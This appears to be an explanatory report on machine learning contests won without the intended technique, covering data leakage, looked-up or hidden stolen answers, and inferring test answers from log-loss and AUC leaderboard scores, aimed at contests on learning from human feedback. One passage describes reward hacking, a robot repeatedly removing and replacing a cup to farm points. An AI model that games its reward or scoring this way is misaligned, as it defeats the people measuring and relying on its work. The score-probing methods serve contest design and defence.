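# How open-method machine learning contests are won without the intended technique, and what this means for contests on learning from human feedback

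## What a machine learning contest measures, and what counts as an unintended win

In a machine learning contest, independent teams build systems for the same task and the organisers rank those systems by a common score. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn a skill from examples or practice instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. Companies hold contests to get a problem solved. Researchers often also want to advance a particular technique, so they choose a task that seems to call for it, offer prizes, and hope that the teams will improve the technique while trying to win.

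The ranking, though, depends only on the score. An open-method contest lets entrants use almost any method, so a team can come first without the technique the organisers had in mind. This is an unintended win. It need not involve dishonesty, and sometimes the winning entry solves the task better than the intended technique would. But the organisers then learn less about their technique than they might infer from the winning score.

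### How a contest works

Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, describe the standard format using the statistician David Donoho's Common Task Framework. It requires training data that anyone can download, competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores entries on cases whose answers the competitors have not seen.

Suppose a botanical garden wants a program that recognises diseased leaves. It publishes a training set of 20,000 photographs with the correct diagnoses, and a test set of another 5,000 whose diagnoses it keeps secret. Teams build their systems on the training set and send in predictions for the test set, and a program counts how many are right. In contests about acting in a world, such as playing a game or steering a robot, the organisers instead supply an environment, usually a simulation, and score what the system does in it. Some tasks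 have no answer key, so people have to judge the entries, which Ustyuzhanin and Carlens call a substantial stretching of the framework.

Most organisers also split the test set in two, without telling entrants which cases belong to which part. As *How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) explains, scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard during the contest, while scores on the other stay secret until the close and form the private leaderboard, which decides the winners. Organisers split the test set because teams can submit many times, usually up to a daily cap, and a team that adjusts its system after every public score gradually fits it to the public answers. *The Ladder* (2015) describes this problem as the entry coming to depend on the data used to evaluate it. The damage is often modest. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) examined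 fifteen years of records from Kaggle, the largest contest platform, and found an average gap of 5–10% between public and private scores.

A small test set also lets luck affect the result. As a rule of thumb for tasks like the leaf diagnosis, *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) recommends reserving at least 100/E test cases, where E is the error rate the organisers expect from the winner. That means 1,000 cases for an expected error rate of 10%, and 10,000 for 1%.

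How much the organisers can learn about an entrant's method depends on what the entrant submits. If teams send only predictions, the organisers can't distinguish the output of a new system from diagnoses a botanist typed in by hand. They can instead ask for the trained system and run it on hidden cases, or ask for the training code and repeat the training themselves. Each step lets them learn more but requires more computing. Escalante and colleagues note that training the largest current models on the organisers' own machines is no longer feasible.

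Prizes range from thousands to millions of dollars, according to Anderson-Cook and colleagues. Escalante and colleagues cite an analysis that found money to be the strongest draw on Kaggle. They also warn that large sums can attract people who care little for the science and who may break the rules or quietly exploit loopholes. The difference between breaking rules and exploiting loopholes matters later in this report.

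### Aiming a contest at a technique

*Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina, 2023) lists advancing the state of the art and drawing a research community's attention to a topic among the purposes of academic contests. A contest can do both cheaply, since most entrants are unpaid. It also yields a comparison that is hard to get otherwise, because hundreds or thousands of approaches are tested on the same new task at the same time, as Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*.

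However, the comparison measures the whole entry, and the technique is only one part of it. The machine learning researcher Frank Hutter, quoted by Escalante and colleagues, points out that in the typical contest each team also decides how to prepare the data, whether to start from a model trained on something else, how to tune the settings and how to combine several models into one. Work on any of these can raise the score substantially. Among skilled teams, the one that can put in the most work therefore often wins, and nobody can say for certain why it did. A new technique is at a particular disadvantage because it usually needs a lot of tuning before it outscores an old one. For this reason, Escalante and colleagues suggest a best-paper award alongside the ranking.

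Organisers who want to learn about a technique can restrict the methods. Hutter proposes an extreme version, in which organisers fix the entire system except for one component and hold a contest on that component alone. One contest might cover only the tuning of settings, another only the design of the neural network. Differences in score then have a fairly clear cause. However, somebody has to enforce the restrictions, and the contest shows only who used the permitted technique best, not whether that technique beats the methods the rules exclude.

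The alternative is to leave the methods open and choose a task that the organisers believe nobody can do well without the technique. The BASALT contests, which aimed to promote learning from human feedback through tasks in the video game Minecraft, did this. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argued in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the real world places no restrictions on how people build AI systems, so a contest should place as few as possible. When a technique wins an open contest, it has beaten everything else the teams thought of trying, which is stronger evidence than a restricted contest can give. But if the organisers were wrong about the task and another method does just as well, a high score is no longer a sign of progress on the technique, and the leaderboard will not show this.

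### Learning from human feedback

For some tasks, people can easily recognise success but find it very hard to define. A contest might, for example, require a simulated robot to tidy a kitchen. Designers usually train an agent (a system that chooses actions) by programming a reward, a formula that gives points for what the agent does, and letting the agent practise until it earns many points. But nobody has a good formula for "tidy". Learning from human feedback replaces the formula with information that people give about what they want. Shah and colleagues use "feedback" for any information about the designer's intent, including examples given in advance as well as corrections.

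Demonstrations are the most direct kind. People steer the robot around the kitchen while the software records, many times a second, what the robot's camera saw and what the person did next. Behavioural cloning then trains an agent to copy them by predicting the recorded action from the recorded view. This resembles leaf diagnosis, with camera views in place of photographs and actions in place of diagnoses, and it shares a weakness. If pulling a cupboard handle makes up one in every 2,000 recorded actions, an agent that never pulls a handle will never put a cup away, but it can still agree with its teachers 99.95% of the time.

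Comparisons require less skill from people, who can watch two clips of the robot at work and say which is better without knowing how to steer it. But an agent in training may need judgments on millions of clips, so researchers train a reward model, a second system that learns from a limited number of comparisons to predict how good people will find a piece of behaviour. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores much as it would on a programmed reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the same procedure for language models, where people compare two written answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT.

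A comparison yields only "A was better than B", while the agent needs a number for each clip. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a score r and treats each human choice as a noisy reflection of the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If clip A has a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. It is 50% if the scores are equal and about 95% if A's score is 3 higher. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

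To train a reward model, researchers show it pairs of behaviours that people have compared and penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Adjusting the model to reduce the total penalty over thousands of pairs moves its scores towards values that fit people's choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that this formula is convenient but not necessary, because a reward model only has to put behaviours in the right order, and other training objectives can achieve that too.

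Bradley-Terry can also rank the entrants in a contest. The organisers use judges' verdicts on pairs of entries to fit a score for each entrant instead of each clip. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) ranks language models from human votes in this way. So a contest on learning from human feedback may use Bradley-Terry both to train an entry's reward model and to decide who wins.

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) describes a related rating system, developed at Microsoft to match players in online games, that also tracks its own uncertainty. For each player it stores a best estimate of skill and a standard deviation, which measures how far off the estimate may be. Each result changes the estimate, by more if the result was a surprise, and further games reduce the uncertainty. On Microsoft's scale, a newcomer began with an estimate of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. The displayed rating was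 the estimate minus three standard deviations, so newcomers started at zero and needed many games to reach a high rating. Two players with the same estimate of 30 would show ratings of 27 and 18 if their standard deviations were 1 and 4. In a contest with paid judges, the organisers can use the standard deviations to see where more comparisons would help. Neither rating system uses information about how an entrant built the entry.

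### What makes a win unintended

The intended technique is the method whose progress the organisers say the contest is meant to advance or measure. An unintended win is a top placing by a team that could have left that technique out and still placed at or near the top. The win is unintended even if the technique appears somewhere in the entry, and whether or not the entrant broke a rule. The label depends on the aim the organisers announced, so the same entry would be an ordinary win in a contest that aimed only to get the task done.

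Suppose the kitchen contest is open-method and exists to advance learning from human feedback. One team ignores the demonstrations and writes a program by hand that goes to the nearest loose object, picks it up, and puts it in the nearest cupboard with space. The judges like its kitchens best, so the team wins honestly, but the win is unintended because the program learned nothing from human feedback.

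Cheating means breaking a rule. If the rules forbid reading data out of the simulator, a team that secretly reads the position of every cup has cheated. Cheating may also produce an unintended win, but a team can cheat while using the intended technique, for example by training an excellent reward model on twice the permitted amount of human feedback.

An overfit entry scores well on the contest's test cases but does worse on new ones. For example, a team might submit 200 versions of its agent and keep the one that did best in the ten public test kitchens, only to find that it does badly in an eleventh. Overfitting is separate from whether an entry used the intended technique, since this agent may have learned everything it does from human feedback and the hand-written program may work in any kitchen. Overfitting has also been less of a problem than many expected. Sculley and colleagues,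 all but one of them Kaggle staff, write that they were deeply surprised by research showing how well public rankings on the platform predicted private ones. They worry at least as much about leakage, where entrants get information about the correct answers that they would not have in the real task.

In reward hacking, the model exploits a flaw in the reward its team gave it. For example, a team gives its robot a point each time it puts a cup in a cupboard, and in training the robot learns to take one cup out and put it back for hours. The team did not want this and is the first to suffer from it. In an unintended win, the entrant finds a way to win without the intended technique, often knowingly, and the organisers suffer. Both can happen at once. If the organisers' scoring formula also gave a point for each placement, the robot's trick might win the contest for its team.

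*Towards impactful challenges* (2023) advises organisers to check, once a contest is over, whether the participants solved the problem they were supposed to solve. The hand-written kitchen program did solve it, so organisers of a contest about a technique also need to check whether the technique contributed to the solution.

Entrants can win in several unintended ways. They may find the answers left in the data or available outside it. They may exploit structure in the test set that the real task lacks, or infer the test set's contents from leaderboard scores. Gaps in a scoring formula can let an entry collect points for something other than the task. Where people or models judge the entries, an entry can appeal to their preferences without doing the task any better. On some tasks, a script of hand-written rules or a classical search through the possible moves performs better than anything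 the other teams trained.

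## Leakage: answers left in the data or found outside it

Entrants seldom need to break into a system to get a contest's answers. Organisers sometimes leave traces of the answers in the files they hand out, or build the test set from publicly available material. Both kinds of leakage have helped decide several well-known contests, and most of the winners were open about using leaks.

### What counts as a leak

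Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target, the thing to be predicted, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". "Legitimately" is hard to define, but Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, had already worked out what it means for predictions about the future, after their team won two medical contests in one year. Their simplest example is a model that predicts sickness from the number of days a person has missed at work. It does very well on past records but can't predict who is about to fall ill, because people take the days off only once they are sick.

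Let x be all the information the model is given about a case, and y the answer. In real use, someone makes the prediction at time t(x), and the answer emerges only later. To avoid leakage, x may include only features that would be available in the same form at t(x), unaltered by anything that happened afterwards, including y itself.

Information that is legitimate to use in one form can leak the answer in another. Rosset and colleagues describe an IBM project that used what IBM knew about each company at the end of 2006 to predict which would buy its products over the following year. Adding the text of the companies' websites seemed to help a lot, but the team had only the current websites, not the 2006 versions that a salesperson could have read before a sale. Companies that had bought IBM's Websphere software often mentioned it on their sites, so the model would have learned that the word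 "Websphere" predicts buying Websphere. The team deleted the obvious words by hand and acknowledged that subtler traces might remain.

For some tasks, such as judging whether a story makes sense, the right answer doesn't depend on when somebody asks. A broader account of leakage by Kapoor and Narayanan, which DataEval's *Data Leakage* summarises, covers these tasks too. It includes cases where information from the test set reaches the model in training, and cases where the test examples differ from those people want to draw conclusions about. Either way, the score overstates how well the system would do in real use.

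### Traces of the answers in the data

Siemens Medical Solutions organised the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data mining contest, around breast cancer. Siemens software had marked suspicious spots in mammograms and described each spot with 117 numbers. Entrants received 102,294 spots from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. One task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. The other was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and including even one patient with cancer disqualified the entry.

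The files also gave each patient an identification number, which should have been arbitrary. The winning team, as Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, recount, examined the data without many preconceptions and found that the numbers fell into clumps with very different rates of cancer:

| Patient number | Patients in the training data | Patients with cancer |
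|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 18 of the 21 |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | None |

The pattern held in the test data too, so the team gave its model each patient's group as an extra feature. The ranking score measured the share of cancer patients an entry found while raising between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image. That range is 0.1 wide, so a perfect score was 0.1. In the team's own trials, the extra feature raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, which means finding about 88% of the cancer patients instead of 83%. The team then reached 0.0930 through ordinary modelling work, averaging several models and reordering the list so that a wider range of patients appeared near the top.

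The winners' final entry scored 0.0933, and Rosset and colleagues give the runner-up's score as 0.089. The patient numbers added roughly 0.005, so without them the winners would have been about level with the runner-up, if the gains add up, which they may not. On the other task, the leak clearly decided the result. When the team's models ranked patients from safest to riskiest without the patient numbers, the first patient with cancer typically appeared within about the first 200. With the numbers, the first appeared at around position 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 patients and credited the leak for its large lead over the next entry.

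The patient number is a good test of the definition because a clinic knows it before anyone looks at the mammogram, so it is literally available when the real prediction is made. Rosset and colleagues argue that its legitimacy depends on how patients came to be in each group. If the numbers happened to distinguish two regions with different cancer rates, a model meant for both regions could fairly use them, although it would be better to give the model the region directly. If patients were in a group because they had cancer, the number is partly a result of the diagnosis, and using it breaks the rule that y must not affect x. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to get more cancer cases, which suggests the second explanation. A new patient would also have a number, but it would carry no information about why somebody had put her in a dataset.

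Deleting the numbers would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict each patient's group from the 117 image features, using only the harmless spots. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.865 for the group with the lowest numbers and 0.75 for the group with the highest. Perhaps the machines had different settings. Any reasonable model could partly infer a patient's group from the images, and so use how common cancer was in that group. The team concluded that all entrants had probably benefited without knowing it, and that all the reported scores were likely too high. Disqualifying the winners would therefore not have shown Siemens how well any entry detected cancer in a new population.

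Deleting the answers from the data can itself reveal them. The same team won a 2008 contest held by INFORMS, a society for operations research, on detecting pneumonia that patients had caught in hospital. The diagnosis could appear in three of the four tables of hospital data, so the organisers had to delete it from each. For patients with no other condition on record, this left entries that were marked as concerning a medical condition but listed none. Every such entry in the test data was a pneumonia case. The winners scored an AUC of 0.88, against 0.83 for second place. They estimated that the leak alone would have scored 0.84, enough to beat the runner-up.

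Rosset and colleagues also reached 0.88 without deliberately coding the leak as a feature, apparently because their software for combining the tables picked it up automatically. So an honest team could have won this way and believed it had built a good pneumonia detector. Rosset and colleagues think such unnoticed leaks are the real danger in applied work, and they recommend being suspicious of results that improve too easily. In one of their experiments, a model scored 0.80 when it treated the number of listed conditions as a quantity. The score rose to 0.88 when the model treated each count as a separate category, so that "none" could have its own meaning, and such a small change should not normally help that much.

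People can also leave traces of the answers in the data just by following instructions. The Story Cloze task was designed to test common-sense understanding of stories, and a research workshop used it in 2017 for a shared task, or academic contest. A system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one story, John likes a girl at work, acts silly to get her attention, and confesses that he wants her to like him more. She gives him a second chance in the right ending, while the wrong ending reads, "John was happy about being rejected."

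The designers had the same person write both endings to each story so that differences between authors could not give the answer away. Both endings had to sound sensible on their own. The designers also tried nine simple methods, and all of them did about as well as guessing. It took a year for any published result to pass 60%.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then built a classifier that ignored the story and used only the length of an ending and the short sequences of words and letters in it. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 percentage points below the previous best result. A neural language model that used the stories scored 67.7%, and combining the two gave 75.2%, a new record. The instruction to write a wrong ending had evidently changed how people wrote. Wrong endings were slightly shorter on average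 (8.47 words against 8.75) and contained fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". Another group working at the same time got 72.5% from the endings alone.

This is Kapoor and Narayanan's second failure, in which the test cases differ from the ones people care about. A reader who wants to know whether a story makes sense doesn't normally have a second version that somebody wrote badly on purpose. No information came from the future here, and nobody looked anything up. The case also shows that a good score may not measure what it was meant to, since a system with no access to the plot came close to the best result on story understanding. Schwartz and colleagues advise designers of language tasks to pay special attention to the instructions they give to writers. The same advice applies to contests on learning from human feedback, which also depend on people producing data on request.

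Similar accidents happen when programs generate the data. Sculley and colleagues describe a 2021 Kaggle contest on finding signs of extraterrestrial technology in radio recordings. The organisers had no real alien signals, so they added artificial ones to some recordings, carefully matching the average and spread of the background. But their code calculated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, and this tiny difference was enough to tell the two kinds of recording apart. The organisers had also processed the files one class at a time and left the original time stamps on them, so entrants could predict the class from the time stamps without analysing any radio signal.

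### Answers anyone could look up

Kaggle's social network challenge, which ran from November 2010 to January 2011, was meant to promote research on link prediction, which is guessing which members of a network are connected. The organisers had copied contact lists from a large website and replaced the users' names with random numbers. Entrants received 7.2 million connections among 1.1 million users. The test set contained 8,960 further pairs, half of them real connections that the organisers had held back and half of them fake.

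During the contest, entrants learned on its forum that the website was Flickr, a photo-sharing service whose contact lists were public. One team realised that if it could match the numbered users to real people, it could check on Flickr whether the test connections existed. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) explain in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* that they first made their own copy of the public network by running a program that collected the contact lists of about two million users. Some users had added or dropped contacts since the organisers made their copy, but the two copies were about 95% similar.

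The next step was to identify a few users without any names to go by. The team took the 20 users with the most incoming links in each copy, on the assumption that most of them would be the same people, as 18 of them were. To work out who was who, they measured how much the followers of each pair of popular users overlapped. Their measure was cosine similarity, which for two sets X and Y is

|X ∩ Y| / √(|X| · |Y|)

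If two users have three followers each and share two of them, the similarity is 2 / √(3 · 3), or about 0.67. These overlaps were about the same in both copies, even though both were incomplete, so the team could use the pattern of overlaps to identify users. In a blog post (2011) with the same title as the paper, Narayanan recalls staring at a page of these numbers for a couple of hours and then writing down the matches. The ten users the team matched were enough to start.

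A program then extended the matches by comparing the already-matched neighbours of each unidentified user with those of possible Flickr accounts. It accepted a match if the two had at least four matched neighbours in common, a similarity of at least 0.5, and a lead of at least 0.2 over the next-best candidate. Each new match helped it find others. After a few hours on an ordinary laptop, it had about 120,000 matches, 99.3% of them correct. A second round with looser criteria concentrated on the users in the test set. The team could then identify both users in 64.7% of the test pairs, with 95.2% accuracy.

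For the final entry, the team kept only its more confident matches, which settled 57.0% of the pairs. For another 18.7%, the team had several candidate identities that all led to the same answer. Only the remaining 24.3% needed conventional machine learning, and the leak helped there too, because the team trained its model on answers it had looked up.

The entry won with an AUC of 0.981. The runners-up reached 0.969 by link prediction alone, using 94 features of the network, and their result is the contest's best evidence about link prediction. Narayanan and colleagues' own machine learning model scored 0.953 on the full test set, a figure that is inflated because the model had trained on part of that set. Without the matching, they would probably not have won.

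The winners had entered to draw attention to this weakness in contests. Once they had a clear lead, they told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and noted that it was novel. The data mining news site KDnuggets reported in *Defeating Machine Learning* (2011) that participants were meant to use machine learning. Although nobody had cheated, the winning score was not evidence of progress on link prediction.

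Most outside sources reveal less of the answers than Flickr did. Sculley and colleagues mention a 2019 contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes whose test data appeared in a research paper, with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it to their advantage.

With large language models, entrants can now use outside answers without searching for them. Sculley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every major language model they had tested, open or proprietary, showed detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets. The models' training text can include old test sets and published solutions, so an entrant who builds on such a model may submit memorized answers in good faith. As a rule of thumb, Sculley and colleagues propose considering test data leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model.

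### Permitted leaks and fraud

Some contests allow outside data as long as entrants share it, so using a leak in them is not necessarily cheating. ASHRAE, an engineering society concerned with buildings, held a contest on Kaggle in late 2019 to compare ways of predicting energy use. Entrants received hourly readings for 2016 from 2,380 meters in 1,448 buildings. They had to predict the readings for 2017, which determined the public leaderboard, and for 2018, which determined the prizes.

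Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, who organised the contest and described it in *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020), knew that readings from some of the buildings were available online. They included those buildings anyway because they wanted a large dataset, and they expected entrants to find the readings. The rules allowed outside data if it was free for everyone and the finder posted it on the contest forum before the entry deadline. To protect the final score, the organisers based it only on buildings whose readings they believed were not public.

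This mostly worked. Entrants found many of the public readings, wrote programs to collect them and shared the results. Several prize-winners used the readings, for example to decide how much weight to give each model they were combining, but they had no exclusive access to them. However, entrants also discovered that a site the organisers had thought private was publishing its data through an online interface, so the organisers removed that site from the final scoring.

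Miller and colleagues had not expected entrants to complain that the public readings were a leak, that using them was unfair, and that they made the public leaderboard less useful. The five prize-winning teams had ranked 14th, 12th, 44th, 48th and 23rd on that leaderboard, though other factors may also have changed the order. Miller and colleagues concluded that the public data had caused more disruption than it was worth. They advise future organisers to keep such data out of even the public leaderboard, or at least to tell entrants about it at the start.

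A team won the PetFinder contest, which ended in 2019, by fraud. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, wanted to predict from a pet's online profile how quickly somebody would adopt it, so that shelters could write better profiles. The contest drew 2,000 teams, and in April that year PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the "well-deserved winners". The first-placed team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle, and hidden them in its program.

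According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team encoded the answers and scattered the decoding steps through many layers of code with dull names such as "process". The program used a stolen answer for only one pet in ten, so that the result would look plausible. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, found the hidden answers nine months after the contest closed, having volunteered to help PetFinder.my put the winning entries to use. He calculated that without them the entry would have scored about 0.428 and come roughly 100th. Vice also reports a nearly perfect winning score of 0.912, which is hard to reconcile with using stolen answers for only a tenth of the pets.

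Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible. He apologised, said he had wanted the ranking points rather than the money, and promised to return the $10,000 prize.

In both the Flickr and the PetFinder contests, the winners took test answers from a website. The Flickr team told the organisers before the contest ended, while the PetFinder team worked hard to hide what it had done. Disclosure protects the organisers as well as the other entrants, because the organisers can then decide whether to accept the result and what to infer from it.

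In 2011, Narayanan and colleagues recommended inspecting the winners' code and banning outside data. But they warned that inspection would catch only an entrant who depended on the looked-up answers alone. A strong team needs just a small advantage, which it can get by training a genuine model on the test answers. The finished model would have a huge number of adjustable values and no list of stolen answers for an inspector to find. The PetFinder team did leave such a list in its code, but it still kept its title for nine months. Minixhofer argues that winners should have to publish their code so that anyone can inspect it. The existing rules required an open-source licence, which didn't oblige the winners to make the code public.

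### Test answers that do not exist yet

Hiding the source of the data is an unreliable defence. The social network organisers had removed all the names, but the shape of the network was enough to restore them. Narayanan and colleagues considered differential privacy, a mathematical method of releasing only information that reveals very little about any one person, to be the only sound protection against such matching. However, organisers would have to release heavily processed data, which is a serious drawback in an open-method contest because it limits the methods entrants can use.

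The time rule suggests a simpler solution, which is to lock the entries before the events to be predicted happen, so that nobody can look up the answers. The social network contest could have asked which new contacts Flickr users would add in the three months after the deadline. Copying the public network would then have been an honest way to gather data. PetFinder.my could have scored the entries on pets that arrived after the deadline. ASHRAE's entrants were predicting 2018 readings at the end of 2019, when all the readings already existed. If the contest had used readings from 2020, the site with the unexpected online interface would have done no harm.

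But a score on future events partly measures how well an entry handles changes in the world, which may not be what the organisers want to know. In the ASHRAE contest, about 73% of the buildings stood on university campuses, and many universities closed in the spring of 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A ranking based on that period might have depended largely on which models happened to cope best with the closures. Organisers also have to wait for the results and keep entrants interested in the meantime. On some tasks, entrants could influence the answers. For example, a dishonest Flickr user could create some of the connections he had predicted.

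Waiting for new test data takes especially long if the event is rare. The KDD Cup organisers needed more cancer cases, so they mixed data from different periods, which created the leak. If 1% of new patients had cancer, as in the second group of patient numbers, the organisers would have needed about 11,800 patients to find another 118 cases.

For a task that isn't about the future, organisers can instead collect new test cases after the deadline. They might commission new stories, take new photographs or build new simulated kitchens, and then run the locked entries on them. This also stops language models from answering from memory, since a model cannot have trained on a story that nobody had written yet. The organisers need to run the entries themselves or allow very little time for sending in predictions. They also have to pay for new data every time, because a test set is no longer new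 once it has been released. They can't keep reporting scores on a test set while entrants revise their systems, because entrants can work out answers from the scores.

Collecting new data also doesn't remove traces that come from the way people produce the data. If the Story Cloze designers had commissioned another thousand stories with the same instructions, the wrong endings would probably have had the same style. The patient numbers in the KDD Cup predicted cancer in the test data just as they had in the training data. To find such traces, organisers can try to solve the task with the important part of the input removed, such as the first four sentences of each story. If a system still does well, something in the remaining data gives the answers away. A poor result does not rule out such traces. The Story Cloze designers' nine simple methods had all failed, even though the style of the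 endings gave many of the answers away.

Contests that rely on human judges have some protection against looked-up answers. In a contest on tidying a kitchen, for example, the judges' verdicts don't exist until someone has watched a robot tidy the kitchen. A contest on predicting preferences that people have already recorded lacks this protection, because its answers are in a file before the first team enters.

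## Test-set structure and feedback from the leaderboard

Even when no answers have leaked, entrants can usually learn about them from the test cases, which they are given without the answers, and from the score they get each time they submit predictions.

### Clues in the choice of test cases

Entrants in a 2010 Kaggle contest tried to predict the results of chess games better than Elo, the standard rating system. Elo gives each player a single rating and, like the Bradley-Terry model, predicts a result from the gap between two ratings. The winner kept this design. *How I won the "Chess Ratings – Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (Sismanis, 2010) describes the main addition as a method to keep the ratings from overfitting a small dataset. The method accounted for how many games each player had played, how recent those games were, and how highly rated the opponents were.

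Chess players tend to meet others of similar strength, so a list of who plays whom contains some information about strength even without the results. This applies to the test games too. In a Swiss-system tournament, for example, each round pairs players who have similar points so far. If a test set lists all six rounds of such a tournament and an unknown player meets the favourite in round six, the unknown player has probably won most of the first five games, whose results are among the answers. Somebody predicting those games beforehand would not know the round-six pairing, so using it breaks the time rule for leakage even though every result is still secret. Organisers could hide the real pairings among made-up ones that don't count towards the score, or release the pairings one round at a time.

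Organisers who run the entries themselves can keep both the test cases and the answers secret. Entrants can then learn about the test set only from their scores, though these can reveal a surprising amount.

### Working out answers from a score

Many contests ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss. This is the penalty used to train reward models, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the test cases. For N cases with yes-or-no answers, let p_i be the entrant's probability that the answer to case i is yes, and let y_i be 1 if it is yes and 0 if it is no. The loss is

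L = −(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

Collecting the terms that contain y_i gives

L = C − (1/N) Σ y_i logit(p_i)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and C = −(1/N) Σ log(1 − p_i). The entrant chose every p_i, and so knows C and all the logits. Only the answers are unknown, and the score reveals the sum of the logits of the cases whose answer is yes, which is N(C − L).

For example, a test set might have three photographs of leaves, each either diseased or healthy. An entrant who has not looked at them submits disease probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.982, because their logits are 1, 2 and 4. C, the loss if all three leaves are healthy, is then 2.486. Each of the eight possible sets of answers produces a different score, because no two selections from 1, 2 and 4 have the same sum. If the leaderboard shows a loss of 0.819, the logits of the diseased leaves add up to 3 × (2.486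 − 0.819), or 5. Only 1 and 4 add up to 5, so the first and third leaves are diseased and the second is healthy.

On a larger test set, the entrant works through a few cases at a time and gives every case outside the current batch a probability of 0.5. The logit of 0.5 is zero, so those cases add the same known amount to the loss whatever their answers are. The batches have to be small because leaderboards round their scores and platforms don't accept probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

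Whitehill (2017) tried this in a real contest and reported the result in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*. Entrants classified images of the cervix to help choose treatments that prevent cancer. There were three categories instead of two, so a batch of six images had 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of answers. Whitehill used a random search to find probabilities that would give each set a distinguishable score, but found none that worked for seven images. The contest allowed five submissions a day. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 answers and a loss of 0.00000 without having downloaded the images. He placed fourth out of 848, tied on score with several others.

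Kaggle had set up this first stage mainly to let entrants see how they were doing. The final ranking, which decided who won the $100,000 in prizes, used a larger test set, and the 512 images made up only a quarter of it. Whitehill assigned equal probabilities to the three categories for every other image and fell to 225th.

The safeguard protected the prize, but 225th out of 848 is still a high place for an entry with no model, even if some of the 848 had dropped out by then. The quarter of the images with known answers still counted in the final score. Equal probabilities on every image would have given a loss of 1.099, and perfect answers on that quarter reduced it to 0.824. A team with a reasonable classifier could have used the same answers to overtake honest rivals. Whitehill recommends scoring final entries only on cases never used for the leaderboard.

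The attack can work even when entrants don't know which test cases the leaderboard scores. In a simulation with 2,048 test cases, of which the leaderboard scored an unknown 512, Whitehill first worked out how many cases counted and then inferred their answers in batches of four. With scores given to five decimal places, 93.6% of the inferred answers were right. With two decimal places, 47.8% were right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Coarser scores make the attack less accurate, but they also give honest entrants less information.

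AUC, the probability that an entry ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, reveals less about the test answers. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) begins with an entrant who assigns four cases probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the first and third cases must be positive and the others negative, because no other set of answers gives that score. An AUC of 1 would be less informative, since three sets of answers fit it.

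On larger test sets, a high score can still reveal some answers with certainty. Suppose an entrant knows that there are 45 negative and 55 positive cases, and gets an AUC of 0.985. If even one of the seven lowest-ranked cases were positive, at least 38 negative cases would rank above it. At least 38 of the 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs would then be in the wrong order, so the AUC could not exceed 0.9847. All seven must therefore be negative. By the same reasoning, the 17 highest-ranked cases must be positive. But a single score can't reveal every answer this way. Whitehill proves that the number of sets of answers that fit a given AUC between 0 and 1 grows exponentially with the number of cases, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical.

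### Climbing the leaderboard with random guesses

Entrants can also raise their public scores without learning any answer for certain. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe one such attack in *The Ladder*. The entrant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score above 50%. For each case, the final entry uses the majority answer from the kept lists.

With 4,000 public cases, a random list gets about 2,000 right, give or take a few dozen. The lists that did better than half are right about 50.6% of the time on the public cases. This is a tiny advantage, but it adds up over many votes, because the advantage grows in proportion to the number of lists while the random noise grows only with its square root. For k submissions and n public cases, the final entry beats 50% by an amount that grows in proportion to

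√(k/n)

Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore doubles the advantage. With 4,000 public cases, a standard approximation gives a public score of about 57% after 400 submissions and 64% after 1,600. The entry is still right only half the time on the private cases, because none of the scores depended on them.

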